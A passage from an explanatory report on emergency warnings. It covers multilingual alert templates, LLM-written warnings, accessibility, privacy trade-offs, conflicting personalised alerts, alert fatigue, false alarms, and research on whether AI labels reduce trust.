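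The Spanish phone alerts do not use AI, although they reach people who have never heard of the translation site. Wireless carriers support only a limited set of characters, and the weather service's own systems use ASCII, an old text standard that has no accented letters. Accents can change the meaning of a Spanish word, as with *papá* (dad) and *papa* (potato). The weather service therefore worked with FEMA and the FCC on Spanish templates that avoid the unsupported characters. ASCII systems cannot transmit Chinese at all.

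The FCC's new rule in the Federal Register (2025) avoids this problem by storing the text on the phone. Phones will hold templates for 18 kinds of alert, in English, 13 other languages and American Sign Language. When an alert arrives, the phone will show the version in its owner's chosen language, followed by the English one. The alerting authority can fill in its name, the place, the time and a link. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Sets Compliance Deadline* (2026) gives carriers until 12 June 2028 to comply. The FCC adopted the rule in January 2025 but did not publish it until that December, a month after 19 state attorneys general demanded it, as Slator's *Over a Dozen Attorneys General Call on FCC* reports.

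The FCC had already rejected machine translation for these alerts, and the attorneys general and New York City argued that it could seriously misinform people. Professional translators wrote the templates instead. Comments from language teachers and community groups then led to changes to the templates in seven languages. Nobody commented on the Arabic, Portuguese or Italian drafts.

The templates' fixed text limits what the alerts can tell people. The phone does not translate what an official types in, so a Korean reader will get the advice in Korean but the place name in English. The alert shows the time when the emergency should end, the format that Bean and colleagues found confusing. The FCC also dropped its proposed general templates for evacuation and sheltering, because an instruction without a reason might confuse people. The fire template does tell people to leave, but there is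 no template for a dam failure or a gunman, so most local orders in those emergencies will probably still go out in English. An LLM could help most with these orders, if someone who knows the language checks the draft.

Some languages are missing altogether. The FCC chose the most widely spoken ones. The weather service gives priority to languages with at least 200,000 speakers who have limited English, if they make up more than 35% of the language's speakers. Its list includes Somali, which the FCC's does not, and leaves out German, Hindi, Italian and Tagalog. Commenters asked the FCC to add others, including Pashto, Nepali, Ukrainian, Bengali and the Mayan language Q'anjob'al, but it declined because nobody had offered a clear rule for choosing among them. Under the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Comment on Implementation* (2024), phones set to a language without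 a template will show the alert in English.

### Writing the warning in another language from the start

The weather service translates finished English warnings. In *CrisiLangs*, Gonella, Menini and Guerini (2026) trained a model to write each warning directly in the reader's language. They took 1,000 events and messages from CrisiText, their earlier English collection. Native speakers put the messages into Italian, German, Greek and Bulgarian, and software translated the event descriptions. They then trained the small Llama 3.1 model on all five languages together, once with FEMA's safety advice in the prompt and once without.

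Training improved the automatic scores in every language. Without training or FEMA's advice, the model wrote messages averaging about 173 characters, little more than half the length of the reference messages. With training, the average was 295.

One native speaker per language, each with experience in crisis communication, then judged messages for 50 events. For each event, they saw three messages generated with different amounts of randomness and chose the best or rejected all three. All five raters chose the least random message most often. The Bulgarian rater rejected all three messages for 13 of the 50 events when the prompt included FEMA's advice, but could always choose one when it did not, though some messages still contained errors. The automatic scores for the two Bulgarian set-ups were almost identical (0.911 and 0.912 for similarity of meaning), so a team that relied on them would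 have missed the problem.

Four of the five raters preferred the messages written without FEMA's advice. In the English experiments, the advice had helped when the model had not been trained on that kind of hazard. Here the model had been trained on the hazards, and Gonella and colleagues suggest that the long instructions may have distracted it from the event.

With only one rater per language, the study cannot show how far other Bulgarians would agree, and the raters judged wording, not whether readers would know what to do. A larger, newer model would probably write better Bulgarian, but the weakness may persist in languages with little text for models to learn from. Gonella and colleagues cite a test of crisis translation in 30 languages, in which quality fell substantially for languages with little training text and when translating out of English. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues note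 that many Indigenous and Alaska Native languages are mainly oral and lack the written material that training requires. AI is therefore likely to be least reliable in many of the languages that the templates leave out.

### Signing, speech and plain words

The FCC estimates that about one in four US adults has a disability. Some of them need warnings in another format. American Sign Language has its own grammar, and some Deaf people read English less easily than they sign. *Inclusive Emergency Alerts for Colorado* (MacPherson-Krutsky, Painter and Villarreal, 2024) cites Kay Chiodo, whose company Deaf Link sells signed alerts, as saying that English text alone is not enough for Deaf people in an emergency.

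The FCC commissioned new versions of its ASL video templates from a certified Deaf interpreter after commenters on the drafts asked for real ASL grammar, less fingerspelling, and facial expressions that fit an emergency. The videos cannot include the place or time, which appear only in the English text that follows. A signer who reads little English would learn that there is a tornado warning but perhaps not where. AI-generated signing could in principle fill that gap, but the weather service is only exploring the idea. It is also considering audio recordings to accompany translated warnings.

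Some improvements don't need AI. A blind Coloradan told MacPherson-Krutsky and colleagues that officials could send plain text, which screen-reading software can speak aloud, instead of pictures of text. In the Colorado survey, 112 of 222 emergency staff were unsure whether their systems could send messages to people with disabilities.

The FCC simplified several templates for people who have difficulty reading. "Flying debris" became "flying objects", and "those with respiratory issues" became "those with trouble breathing". An LLM can make changes like these in seconds. In June 2026 the FCC also asked for comments on adding symbols that match the type of emergency, which could help people who cannot read English or cannot read at all. It declined a request from New York City's emergency department to name language and accessibility in its goals for the alert system, saying the existing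 goals already cover them.

Most of this rests on comments and expert opinion. Lim's results on pictograms and simpler terms for older people are a weak exception. There seems to be no trial comparing how Deaf, blind or older people respond to AI-adapted warnings with how they respond to a good standard alert.

### The price in personal data

Personalised advice depends on information about the recipient, which someone has to hold. The options for holding it differ in what the authority learns and who is left out.

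| Route | What the authority holds | What can be personal | Who tends to miss out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast to all phones | Nothing about the receiver | Place, and language if the phone has a template | People with old phones or unsupported languages |
| Opt-in list | Phone number or email, often an address | Whatever subscribers have supplied | People who never sign up, and visitors |
| Registry of people needing help | Name, address, health or mobility needs | Advice and physical help | People who do not register or whose entry is out of date |
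| App | Possibly nothing | Language and place | People without a smartphone or who have not heard of the app |
| Adaptation on the phone | Nothing | Whatever the owner has entered | People with older phones, and owners who enter nothing |

Low enrolment is the main weakness of opt-in lists. Most places in the Colorado survey reported that fewer than 40% of people had signed up. Suppose that 40% of adults subscribe in a hypothetical town of 10,000 adults, and that 30% of people act on a general broadcast and 60% act on a personal message. If personal messages replaced the broadcast, 2,400 people would act instead of 3,000, even though the personal messages double the response rate. If subscribers received personal messages and everyone else received the broadcast, 4,200 would act.

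The people who sign up are also unlikely to be typical. Registration usually requires a steady phone number or email address, which some Deaf people and people on low incomes lack. Colorado's Office for New Americans told the researchers that people with limited English may be wary of giving personal details to the government. One woman who commented on the Colorado study lived, worked and took her child to school in three different places, each with its own sign-up. If only subscribers get personal advice, the best warnings will go to people who already find it easy to deal with public offices.

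Coverage also depends on what each county can afford. Some Colorado counties pay for signed or translated alerts and others cannot, so a Deaf person may get an alert in ASL while a Deaf person in the next county does not. The same gap can affect the more than 250,000 Coloradans with limited English. A statewide system would spread the cost. A representative of the alert company Everbridge said that Oregon, Florida and Connecticut already let local authorities use a state system free of charge.

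A registry allows the most detailed advice, such as the invented message to Ana Ortega about her mother's oxygen. But that message would mislead her if her mother had moved into a care home in March and nobody had updated the entry. A burglar, or anyone else who obtained the list, could also learn where frail people live. The fire service can use a registry to send someone to the door, which no message can replace, however well worded.

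Apps can work with much less information. ReachWell, which some Colorado authorities use, translates alerts into many languages without requiring personal details, but people still have to know about the app and install it.

If phones adapt the alerts themselves, authorities do not need a list of people's needs, and people do not need to sign up. With the FCC's templates, the authority will send one alert and each phone will show it in the language its owner has set, so neither the authority nor the carrier needs to record who reads Vietnamese. A phone could also use other settings, such as "I use a wheelchair", to put the matching advice first. The FCC's 2024 proposal set no 360-character limit for the templates because the text is already on the phone, so there could be room for such advice.

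Text stored in advance can include advice for a wheelchair user to leave before the lifts lose power, but not which route is step-free that night. The authority would have to send that information with the alert. A small language model on her phone could then combine it with her settings while keeping her health details on the device, but no official would see the resulting message. To reach people without a suitable phone, counties will still need radio, sirens and, for some evacuations, door-to-door visits by someone who speaks the right language.

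## Could many different versions weaken a warning?

If phones or emergency offices adapt each alert to its reader, people in the same street will receive different texts about the same danger, and many will compare them. Warning researchers recommend that a warning be specific, so that readers can tell who should act, where and by when. They also recommend that it be consistent, both within itself and with earlier messages, and the National Academies advise senders to explain any changes since the last one. These two qualities can conflict when alerts are personalised. A single text is easy to keep consistent, but many readers have to work out whether it applies to them. An office that sends 200 versions can be far more specific, but it then has 19,900 pairs of texts that could contradict each other.

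Even without AI, officials confuse people with too many variants of alerts. The US has two nationally recognised alerts for missing people, and Sutton told Congress that state legislatures have created more than 40 others, including the Silver Alert, the Purple Alert and Levi's Call. A driver who crosses a state line may see an unfamiliar name for a familiar situation and not know what to do.

### Two neighbours and one fire

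Suppose a wildfire threatens the invented town of Millbrook. Priya, at 12 Oak Lane, uses a wheelchair and needs 40 minutes to get into her van. Her next-door neighbour Tom can leave in five. The fire could reach the lane in about an hour and a half, so the emergency office sends Priya this text:

> Millbrook Emergency Office: WILDFIRE west of Oak Lane. LEAVE NOW by Hill Road and go to Northside School.

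Tom receives a different one:

> Millbrook Emergency Office: WILDFIRE west of Oak Lane. GET READY to leave. Pack medicines and keep your phone on.

Although each text suits its reader, people check with others before they act, and the nearest person to ask is a neighbour. When Priya and Tom compare their texts, they find different official answers about whether they have to leave now. The National Academies report that people are more likely to act when they see or hear of others acting, so seeing that Tom isn't loading his car may persuade Priya to wait. Tom might decide that his own text is out of date and leave at once, or that the office is confused and he should wait for a third message.

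In the study by Wood and colleagues, fuller messages reduced milling. The researchers explain that people mill to make sense of an uncertain situation. This suggests that contradictory messages would increase milling, because they would bring back uncertainty that each message alone would have resolved. However, the study compared messages of different lengths and did not test what happens when neighbours receive conflicting ones.

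In the closest experiment, reported in *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, Su, Burgeno and Joslyn asked 349 students to advise schools whether to close for snow. For each of 24 imaginary storms, the students saw two forecasts from different providers, which sometimes agreed and sometimes differed by two inches. The students started with 120 points and lost two for closing a school, or six for leaving it open on a day with six inches of snow or more. Closing was therefore the better choice whenever the chance of at least six inches was above one in three.

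Disagreement between the forecasters did not significantly reduce the students' trust, but inaccuracy did. On a six-point scale, trust averaged 3.5 after an accurate forecast and 2.4 after a wrong one. Students treated disagreement as a sign that the weather was uncertain, and they decided more cautiously. By that logic Tom would leave early, which is the safer mistake for him. However, the students were comparing two companies' estimates of a number, and few people would be surprised that those differ. Tom and Priya have different instructions from the same office, which is supposed to know what each of them should do.

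Conflicting warnings may have made people less cautious in a real disaster. Su and colleagues cite a survey after Hurricane Katrina suggesting that inconsistent evacuation orders contributed to African Americans' reluctance to leave. People who already have reason to distrust the authorities may take a contradiction as confirmation, whereas students in a laboratory see ordinary uncertainty about snow.

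Contradictions are also a concern in health advice, because people have weeks to notice them and years to remember them. In *Adverse Outcomes Associated With Media Exposure to Contradictory Nutrition Messages* (2014), Rebekah Nagler analysed a national US survey and found that people who had come across more contradictory reports about foods such as wine, fish and coffee were more confused about nutrition and more inclined to dismiss nutrition research. People with these attitudes also tended to have weaker intentions to follow undisputed advice, such as eating vegetables and exercising. The survey cannot establish whether the contradictions caused the doubt, since sceptical people may notice contradictions more. If the contradictions did cause it, a health department that sends clashing texts about measles could also weaken its next campaign on another topic.

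Oak Lane has a fairly simple remedy. The office could give both neighbours the whole plan:

> Millbrook Emergency Office: WILDFIRE west of Oak Lane could reach homes by 6 PM. If you need extra time or help, LEAVE NOW by Hill Road. Everyone else on Oak Lane: pack now and LEAVE BY 5 PM.

Priya's copy could open with her instruction and Tom's with his, as long as both instructions appear in both copies. When they compare phones, they see the same plan and the reason for the difference. Tom also learns that someone on the lane may need help, without the office revealing who.

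### Different words or different advice

Versions can differ in wording while the advice stays the same. A Vietnamese translation, a text in plainer English and a 90-character summary of the Oak Lane plan can all give the same place, danger, action and deadline, so neighbours who compare them will find that they agree. The risk is that rewording changes the advice. If a model rewrites "leave by 5 PM" as "leave this evening" in one version out of 50, some households will leave too late. An office can guard against this by fixing the place, action and deadline for each group and letting only the other words vary.

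Sometimes the advice itself has to differ. In a staged evacuation, officials move the people in most danger first so that others do not block the road. Suppose the only road out of a town carries 1,000 cars an hour. The district near the fire has 500 cars and 45 minutes to get out, while the district further away has 1,000 cars and two hours. If everybody leaves at once and the queue is evenly mixed, only 750 cars will get out in 45 minutes, about 250 of them from the near district. The other 250 cars from that district will still be in the queue when the fire arrives. If the near district goes first, all its cars are out within half an hour, and the last car from the far district leaves an hour later, with 30 minutes to spare.

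The plan depends on the far district waiting. If half its drivers see a friend's "LEAVE NOW" and join the queue, about 125 cars from the near district will still be in it after 45 minutes. That is better than no staging, but it's a serious delay to risk by not explaining why the two texts differ. A text saying "Your district leaves at 5 PM so that homes beside the fire can get out first" gives people a reason to wait.

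Mistakes are more dangerous in a chemical release, because someone downwind who should stay indoors could drive into the cloud if they copy people leaving the area near the source.

Correct health advice can also differ from person to person. Doctors do not give the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine during pregnancy, so a health department might tell a pregnant woman to wait until after the birth and urge her sister to book a dose this week. If the messages don't give the reason, the sister may conclude that the vaccine is unsafe. In this case the department has time to explain, and can do so in a sentence.

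### Messages that reach the wrong person

No one can ensure that a warning reaches only its intended reader. Parker, Jackson and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring the Effect of the Diffusion of Geo-Targeted Emergency Alerts*, simulated how alerts aimed at a small area spread as people pass them on. The National Academies, summarising this line of research, say that people who receive a closely targeted alert still forward it to others outside the zone. Forwarding can speed up the response, because some people hear the warning from more than one source. But someone officials want to stay indoors may also receive a friend's message to evacuate.

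Forwarding warnings is too useful to discourage. According to *Why it can be hard to warn people about dangers like floods*, people need several warnings before they feel any urgency, and word from another person is especially effective. The disaster researcher Dennis Mileti said that the phone alert system "is fast. Mama is faster." People outside the danger zone may also have good reasons to want its alerts, for instance if their child's school is inside it. A personalised text should therefore still make sense on someone else's phone. "Leave now by Hill Road" could send a forwarded reader the wrong way. Naming the intended recipients, as in "Oak Lane residents who need extra time: leave now by Hill Road", would show that the instruction is for someone else.

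Phone networks also deliver alerts to the wrong people. A US broadcast may overshoot its target by a tenth of a mile, enough to cover both sides of Oak Lane and the next street. In 38 tests with emergency agencies, the FCC found that geofencing, in which the phone checks whether it is inside the target area, worked only about a third of the time. The FCC sought partners for those tests in 2022, and newer phones may do better. In France, a tsunami exercise in January 2024 set off phones 20 km from the Mediterranean coast (Douvinet, Cain and Jaffrezic, 2026, *Désactiver les alertes d'urgence sans fil*).

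When every district gets the same advice, an alert that reaches people outside its target area is merely irrelevant to them. But if neighbouring districts get different advice, people near the boundary may receive both instructions, and both will be genuine. Splitting a town into small zones creates more of these boundaries.

### Too many alerts

US authorities sent nearly 96,000 phone alerts between 2012 and early 2025, about 20 a day across the country. In 2023 and 2024, Romania sent 7,158, 85% of them about bears, while France sent 59, according to Douvinet and colleagues. People who receive many seemingly irrelevant alerts may stop paying attention or switch alerts off, which is known as alert fatigue.

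In July 2025, Alice Claiborne was staying with her mother beside the Guadalupe River in Texas when her phone sounded after one in the morning. In CBS News' *Too many Amber Alerts may be causing "notification fatigue"*, she recalls assuming it was an AMBER Alert, which police send about abducted children, and going to bed. "You get used to the sound," she said. It was a flash flood warning. Her family was trapped for a couple of days but survived, while more than 100 other people died. The alert described the flood as dangerous and life-threatening, but the wording made no difference because she had already guessed from the sound what it was about.

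Immediately after FEMA sent a test alert to the whole country on 4 October 2023, RAND ran a survey that measured how many people turn alerts off. RAND's *Alerting the Nation* (2024) reports that the survey drew 80,161 usable responses. About 91% of adults with working mobile phones reported receiving the test. Nobody can opt out of that kind of national alert, but the FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2025) reports that 17.5% of adults with phones had switched off at least one of the other types. They had most often switched off AMBER Alerts.

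The rate was below 5% in six states, between 21% and 24% in five others, and 29.5% in Texas. Texas sends more AMBER Alerts than any other state, including a record 54 in 2024, and routinely sends them statewide. The FCC describes people being woken by alerts about a search on the other side of a large state. CBS News reports that most children in AMBER Alerts are found within 50 miles of where they disappeared, so alerts limited to a smaller area could reach most of the people able to help.

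The survey supports a link between frequent, irrelevant alerts and opting out, but it cannot show that one causes the other. Texans may differ from people in the low-rate states in other respects, such as their attitude to government messages. On The Alerting Authority, a podcast that Sutton co-hosts, RAND's Rachel Steratore stressed in *Do Alerts Really Work?* that the findings are correlations. She said that opt-out rates were almost three times as high among people with subsidised phones, even though they were slightly more likely to have received the test. Adults under 36 also opted out more often and were less likely to have heard of the alert system. If the pattern is right, alert fatigue reduces protection more for poorer households, and better wording will not reach anyone who has switched the alerts off.

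In *Opting Out* (2025), Sutton and Michele Wood studied why people opt out of alerts, drawing on 122 emergency managers and 2,204 members of the public. Both groups blamed too many alerts, irrelevant alerts and poor content. According to Douvinet and colleagues' summary, the study found four forms of fatigue: the mental strain of staying on guard, the emotional strain of fear, physical distress, and weariness from repeatedly deciding what to do. Sutton told Congress that researchers still do not know whether fatigue is the reason people opt out. A personalised text could make deciding easier, since a reader who is told that a flood is two streets away has less to work out, but it would not reduce the fright of a siren at 3 am.

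Fatigue can also build up from unofficial warnings. Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth* describes an Australian study in which fatigue was highest at the start of the fire season and then fell. The researchers connected this to months of winter news reports about the coming fires. An authority that counts only its own alerts may therefore underestimate how tired of warnings its audience is.

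### Would finer targeting mean fewer alerts?

Alert fatigue depends on how many alerts each phone receives, so the effect of sending many versions depends on the channel. In a county with ten districts that each flood once in a season, sending every flood alert to everyone would give each household ten alerts, nine of them about other districts. Targeting alerts by district would give each household one. *Geo-targeting Performance of Wireless Emergency Alerts in Imminent Threat Scenarios* (Gonzales, Kraus and colleagues, 2016) examines how precisely alerts can be targeted to warn people in danger without disturbing everyone else.

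If an office broadcasts separate alerts for wheelchair users, parents and dog owners, it will set off every phone in the district three times. With a subscriber list, it could send each text only to the group it was written for, and most households would receive only one. Versions for different groups should go through channels that can tell the groups apart, or be combined in one broadcast.

Updates also increase the number of messages. Tornado warning areas stay fixed on the map while the storm moves, and the National Academies describe a proposal to redraw them as it travels. This would release people behind the storm sooner and warn people ahead of it more precisely, but the phone system would have to carry more messages. Technical faults can increase the number further. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC, 2025) acknowledged that some phones sounded repeatedly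 at night during the Kamchatka tsunami event, although the emergency agency had issued only two alerts. The agency requires any further alert to contain new information or advice.

That rule will be harder to keep when drafting takes seconds. A tired official who has to write each update has a reason to ask whether anyone needs it, but if an AI tool offers her a new version for every district every ten minutes, she has to make an effort to stop sending them. Dowdall, Mattson and Conover report in *FCC opens comment period on modernizing the nation's alerting systems* that in August 2025 the FCC asked whether more alerts from local officials would increase fatigue and how to limit it.

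A 2025 FCC order requires phone companies to support silent alerts, which appear on the screen without the usual sound, vibration or both. A county could make updates less intrusive by sending the first evacuation message with sound and later ones as silent alerts. The commission declined to let users permanently mute all alerts, because they might miss a warning that required immediate action. Sutton testified in December 2025 that it was uncertain when silent alerts would be fully available.

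Narrower targeting also risks leaving people in danger without an alert. In the tornado simulations that the National Academies describe, broadcasting only from phone masts inside the warning area disturbed fewer people outside it, but adding the neighbouring masts left fewer people unwarned in cities and mixed areas. Missing a flood alert because the zone was one street too small is far worse for a resident than receiving an irrelevant message.

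### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows. Forecasters call this share the false alarm ratio. The fear is that residents will learn from false alarms to ignore later warnings.

The strongest evidence that false alarms weaken later warnings comes from deaths and injuries. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter analysed US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and compared areas by the share of tornado warnings that were false alarms. With other factors held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. But the researchers could not observe whether the victims had ignored a warning, and areas with many false alarms may differ in ways the data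 do not show.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Joseph Trainor and colleagues surveyed residents and found that people in counties with higher actual false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action, which fits the casualty figures. But residents' own impressions of how often warnings were false were related to neither the actual ratio nor whether they had taken protective action.

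*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern US, which also found no link between perceived and actual false alarm ratios. In these surveys, however, neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings predicted protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Oddly, those who perceived more false alarms were more likely to take shelter.

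Perceptions and records diverge partly because residents and forecasters count different things. If a tornado crosses an empty field four miles away, the forecasters record a correct warning, while a resident who saw only rain may remember a false alarm. If the storm produces no tornado but brings down her fence, she may remember a good warning that the forecasters count as false. Few people keep a tally, and few know where each warning's boundary lay. The odd result may arise because people who follow warnings closely notice more of the false ones and are also readier to take shelter.

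The actual false alarm ratio could affect people who do not know it if neighbours and local broadcasters gradually become more relaxed after many uneventful warnings and residents copy them. Alternatively, the ratio may be a proxy for another cause of casualties, such as storms that are hard to forecast and therefore also more dangerous. The casualty study is a reason to take false alarms seriously, but the size of their effect remains uncertain because the two surveys disagree about whether actual ratios change behaviour.

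Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants used often-wrong advice to decide whether to salt roads. In the normal condition, 29 of the 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms. Adding nine more lowered trust and led to worse decisions, but the researchers called false alarms only a "subtle" factor. Giving participants the probability of freezing increased compliance more than reducing the number of false alarms did.

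Adding a probability seems to clash with the research summarised by the National Academies, which favours a confident tone even when the facts are uncertain. A sender can do both by being open about the uncertainty of the hazard and firm about the action. An invented tornado warning might read, "About one in four warnings like this is followed by a tornado. Go to your basement now." Participants in the road-salting research risked only virtual money, so their decisions cannot show whether the first sentence would lead a family to take shelter or encourage them to risk staying where they are.

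## Will people trust a warning written by AI?

After several false alarms, a resident judges the next warning partly by who sent it, and if she learns that AI wrote it, she has more to judge. Suppose a flood alert from Millbrook's emergency office ends with the words "written with AI". She may doubt the office, because leaving a warning to a machine looks careless. She may doubt the content, such as whether Hill Road is really open. Or she may doubt the AI tool, whoever uses it. She may have one of these doubts without the others. For example, she may think highly of the office but suspect that its software gets roads wrong, or distrust the office but believe the alert because she can see the river from her window.

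### Trust in the office and in the tool

People who distrust the sender of a warning tend to act later, or not at all. *How trust shapes individual resilience to natural hazards* (Nicholas, Donovan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 studies from 32 countries and territories. In surveys after floods in Germany and the UK, people who distrusted the authorities more were more likely to delay evacuating. In Tacloban in the Philippines, some people ignored evacuation orders because they doubted official warnings. In India, messages from trusted political leaders got more people to leave before Cyclone Phailin. In the US, people who considered their local forecasters competent were more willing to evacuate.

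The review separates trust in an institution's ability from trust in its intentions, and an AI label could damage either. Readers who think AI makes mistakes may doubt that the office can get the facts right, and readers who see AI as a way to cut corners may doubt that the office cares.

Greater trust does not always mean better protection. The review counted 209 links between trust and some measure of resilience, of which 58% were positive and 33% negative. In Wenchuan, China, and in Jordan, people who trusted the government more had prepared less, apparently because they felt safer. That pattern mostly concerns preparation when there is no emergency. Trust in an office is more clearly useful when that office orders people to evacuate, though most of these studies are surveys, which cannot prove that trust caused people to leave.

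A paper from the Met Office, the UK's weather service, found that about 78% of people rated physics-based models as accurate for daily and severe weather, compared with about 45% for AI forecasts, according to Meteorological Technology International. The question was about forecasting, not writing, but readers may confuse the two when they see a short label. A resident who reads "written with AI" may think that a computer guessed where the flood would go, when an official took the facts from river gauges and used AI only for the wording.

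People may trust AI too much in conversation. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". This is dangerous if the chatbot has no access to current alerts and implies that conditions are calm. People might therefore believe a wrong answer from a friendly app even if an AI label makes them doubt a correct alert from the county.

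### What an AI label does to belief

Researchers usually test labels by giving everyone the same text and telling some of them that AI wrote it. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported that such labels made people trust news headlines less and less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. *The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, summarises their explanation that most readers assumed AI had done all the work. When a definition explained that AI had only helped with the draft or made it clearer, the labels no longer had this effect.

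Four later experiments measured what readers believed and also what they thought, learned or intended to do.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC news page. For about half, the article ended with an AI icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The researchers drew participants at random from the population, so the result is more representative than most.

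Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, asked 1,601 Americans for their views on one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants then read an argument for the policy written by GPT-4o and gave their views again. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written the argument, another that a human policy expert had, and a third nothing about the author.

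The other two experiments used health messages. Chang, Cai and Zhao (2025), in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, recruited 480 smokers. Most read a ChatGPT text on the harms of smoking, which the researchers attributed either to AI or to a coalition of experts and writers. The rest read about how tobacco grows. Long and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans four real CDC posts about subjects such as strep throat and hearing loss. Some participants saw a badge and a caption saying that AI had generated or edited the posts.

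| Study | AI label compared with | Belief | Views, learning and intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No label | Perceived accuracy 0.16 points lower on a 5-point scale | Less interest in the policy, no significant change in support |
| Gallegos and colleagues | No label | No significant change in perceived accuracy | No significant change in how far views moved |
| Chang and colleagues | Human experts | Source credibility 5.49 instead of 5.85 out of 7 | No difference in perceived risk or intention to quit |
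| Long and colleagues | No AI label at first | Message credibility 0.18 points lower on a 7-point scale | Slightly fewer correct answers, no difference in clicks for more information |

Labels slightly lowered belief in three of the four experiments. They had no detectable effect in any experiment on what people thought of a policy or intended to do.

### Why belief can fall while persuasion does not

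An AI label gives people an obvious reason to rate a source as less credible, but when a survey asks for their view on an issue, such as whether colleges should pay athletes, they can draw on the argument itself, which is the same with or without the label. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that their texts stayed persuasive when labelled because they relied on logic and evidence, and think that a more personal style might fare worse.

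This result is fairly firm. The arguments moved people's views by an average of 9.7 points out of 100, and the data are compatible with a label reducing this by at most 1.7 points compared with no label, which is less than a fifth of the effect. Older participants were an exception, as arguments labelled as AI-written persuaded them about three points less than arguments labelled as human-written. This is a concern for heatwave messages because older people are most at risk.

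The smoking result is weaker evidence. None of the texts made smokers more inclined to quit than the essay on tobacco plants did, so there was no gain for an AI label to reduce. The threatening versions did raise smokers' sense of risk, and this rise did not depend on the stated author. Chang and colleagues also cite Huang and Wang's meta-analysis of 121 experiments, in which AI communicators changed attitudes and behaviour as much as human ones did but changed intentions less.

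A flood alert gives readers little evidence to weigh, so someone who can't see Bridge Street has to take the office's word that it is under water. A loss of belief may therefore do more harm in an emergency than in a debate about college sport. Long and colleagues measured a drop in credibility of about a fifth of a standard deviation. If 600 of every 1,000 people would otherwise have left, and that drop carried over fully to action, about 515 would leave. The policy experiments suggest that much less would carry over, but they tested text that is easier to believe on its merits.

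People also have to notice a label for it to have any effect. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a German experiment on nutrition advice in which an AI label made no meaningful difference to readers' ratings, but only about 42% of readers shown the label reported that the text had mentioned a source. Gallegos and colleagues made their labels hard to miss, and about nine in ten participants believed them. Many frightened people might not read a label at the end of an alert, in which case it would neither put them off nor inform them.

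Public familiarity with AI has also grown since these experiments. Gallegos et al., Wang et al. and Long et al. all collected their data in 2024, and 53% of the Britons Wang et al. asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. The AI label had a smaller negative effect on participants who had first read a short explanation of the technology. That effect may therefore have shrunk since 2024, or it may have grown because people have encountered AI errors and become warier.

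### When the text is a disaster warning

*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 residents of China. Participants trusted warnings from the government more than warnings from AI. When both sources agreed, trust rose further and participants were more inclined to protect themselves. When the two conflicted, participants tended to follow the warning with the higher alert level, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. The study's summary doesn't give the size of these differences.

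The result suggests that an app repeating an official warning could help people confirm it, and that people who see a calm message beside an alarming one will usually choose caution. However, a resident who asks only a chatbot sees just one message.

*To run or not to run*, a conference abstract from July 2025, describes an experiment closer to a real alert. Its 420 participants, from a densely populated and disaster-prone community, were to see a social media post about an approaching hurricane, attributed to either AI or a person. In half the cases, the post would give a shelter address and route that local people could easily recognise as wrong. The researchers expected people to find the AI alerts less credible. They also expected an AI mistake to reduce trust more than a human one, because earlier studies found that people judge AI failures more harshly when the stakes are high. The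 abstract gives no results. If the predictions are right, labelling a warning as AI-written would make it somewhat less credible even when it is correct, and less credible still after the first error.

Neither study covers the case an emergency office is most likely to face, in which it drafts an alert with AI but sends it under its own name, with a note about how it wrote the text. In the Chinese experiments AI was a rival sender, and in the hurricane experiment it was the stated source of the post. The only evidence on disclosed AI drafting comes from policy, news and health texts, and some business texts. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses* describes a study in which readers found company crisis statements more credible when they believed a person had written them.

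### Should an office say that it used AI?

Residents rely on warnings for their safety, so honesty gives them some claim to know when the office has used AI to write one. There is also a practical reason to tell them, which is that someone may find out anyway. Long and colleagues tested the effect of late discovery by showing one group the CDC posts without a label, then telling them that news reports had revealed the agency's hidden use of AI. This group rated the CDC's trustworthiness half a point lower on a 7-point scale than people who had seen a label from the start. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (Long, 2025) reports preliminary results in the same direction from a separate experiment with 997 people. An AI byline made no significant difference to a news story's credibility, but late disclosure lowered the credibility of both the story and its source.

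Emergency offices run a real risk of such exposure because many forbid generative AI while their staff use it privately. A director may honestly tell a reporter that the office does not use AI, then learn that its staff do.

The argument against labels is that they may make true warnings less effective. In the CDC experiment, participants who saw an AI label learned less from the posts. Long and colleagues describe this as 17% less information retained, but their figure is a 17% fall in the odds of answering a question correctly. Participants answered about 79% of the questions correctly on average, and a 17% fall in the odds would lower that to about 76%. That loss is small for posts about hearing protection, but it would matter more if people reading an emergency warning forgot which road was open.

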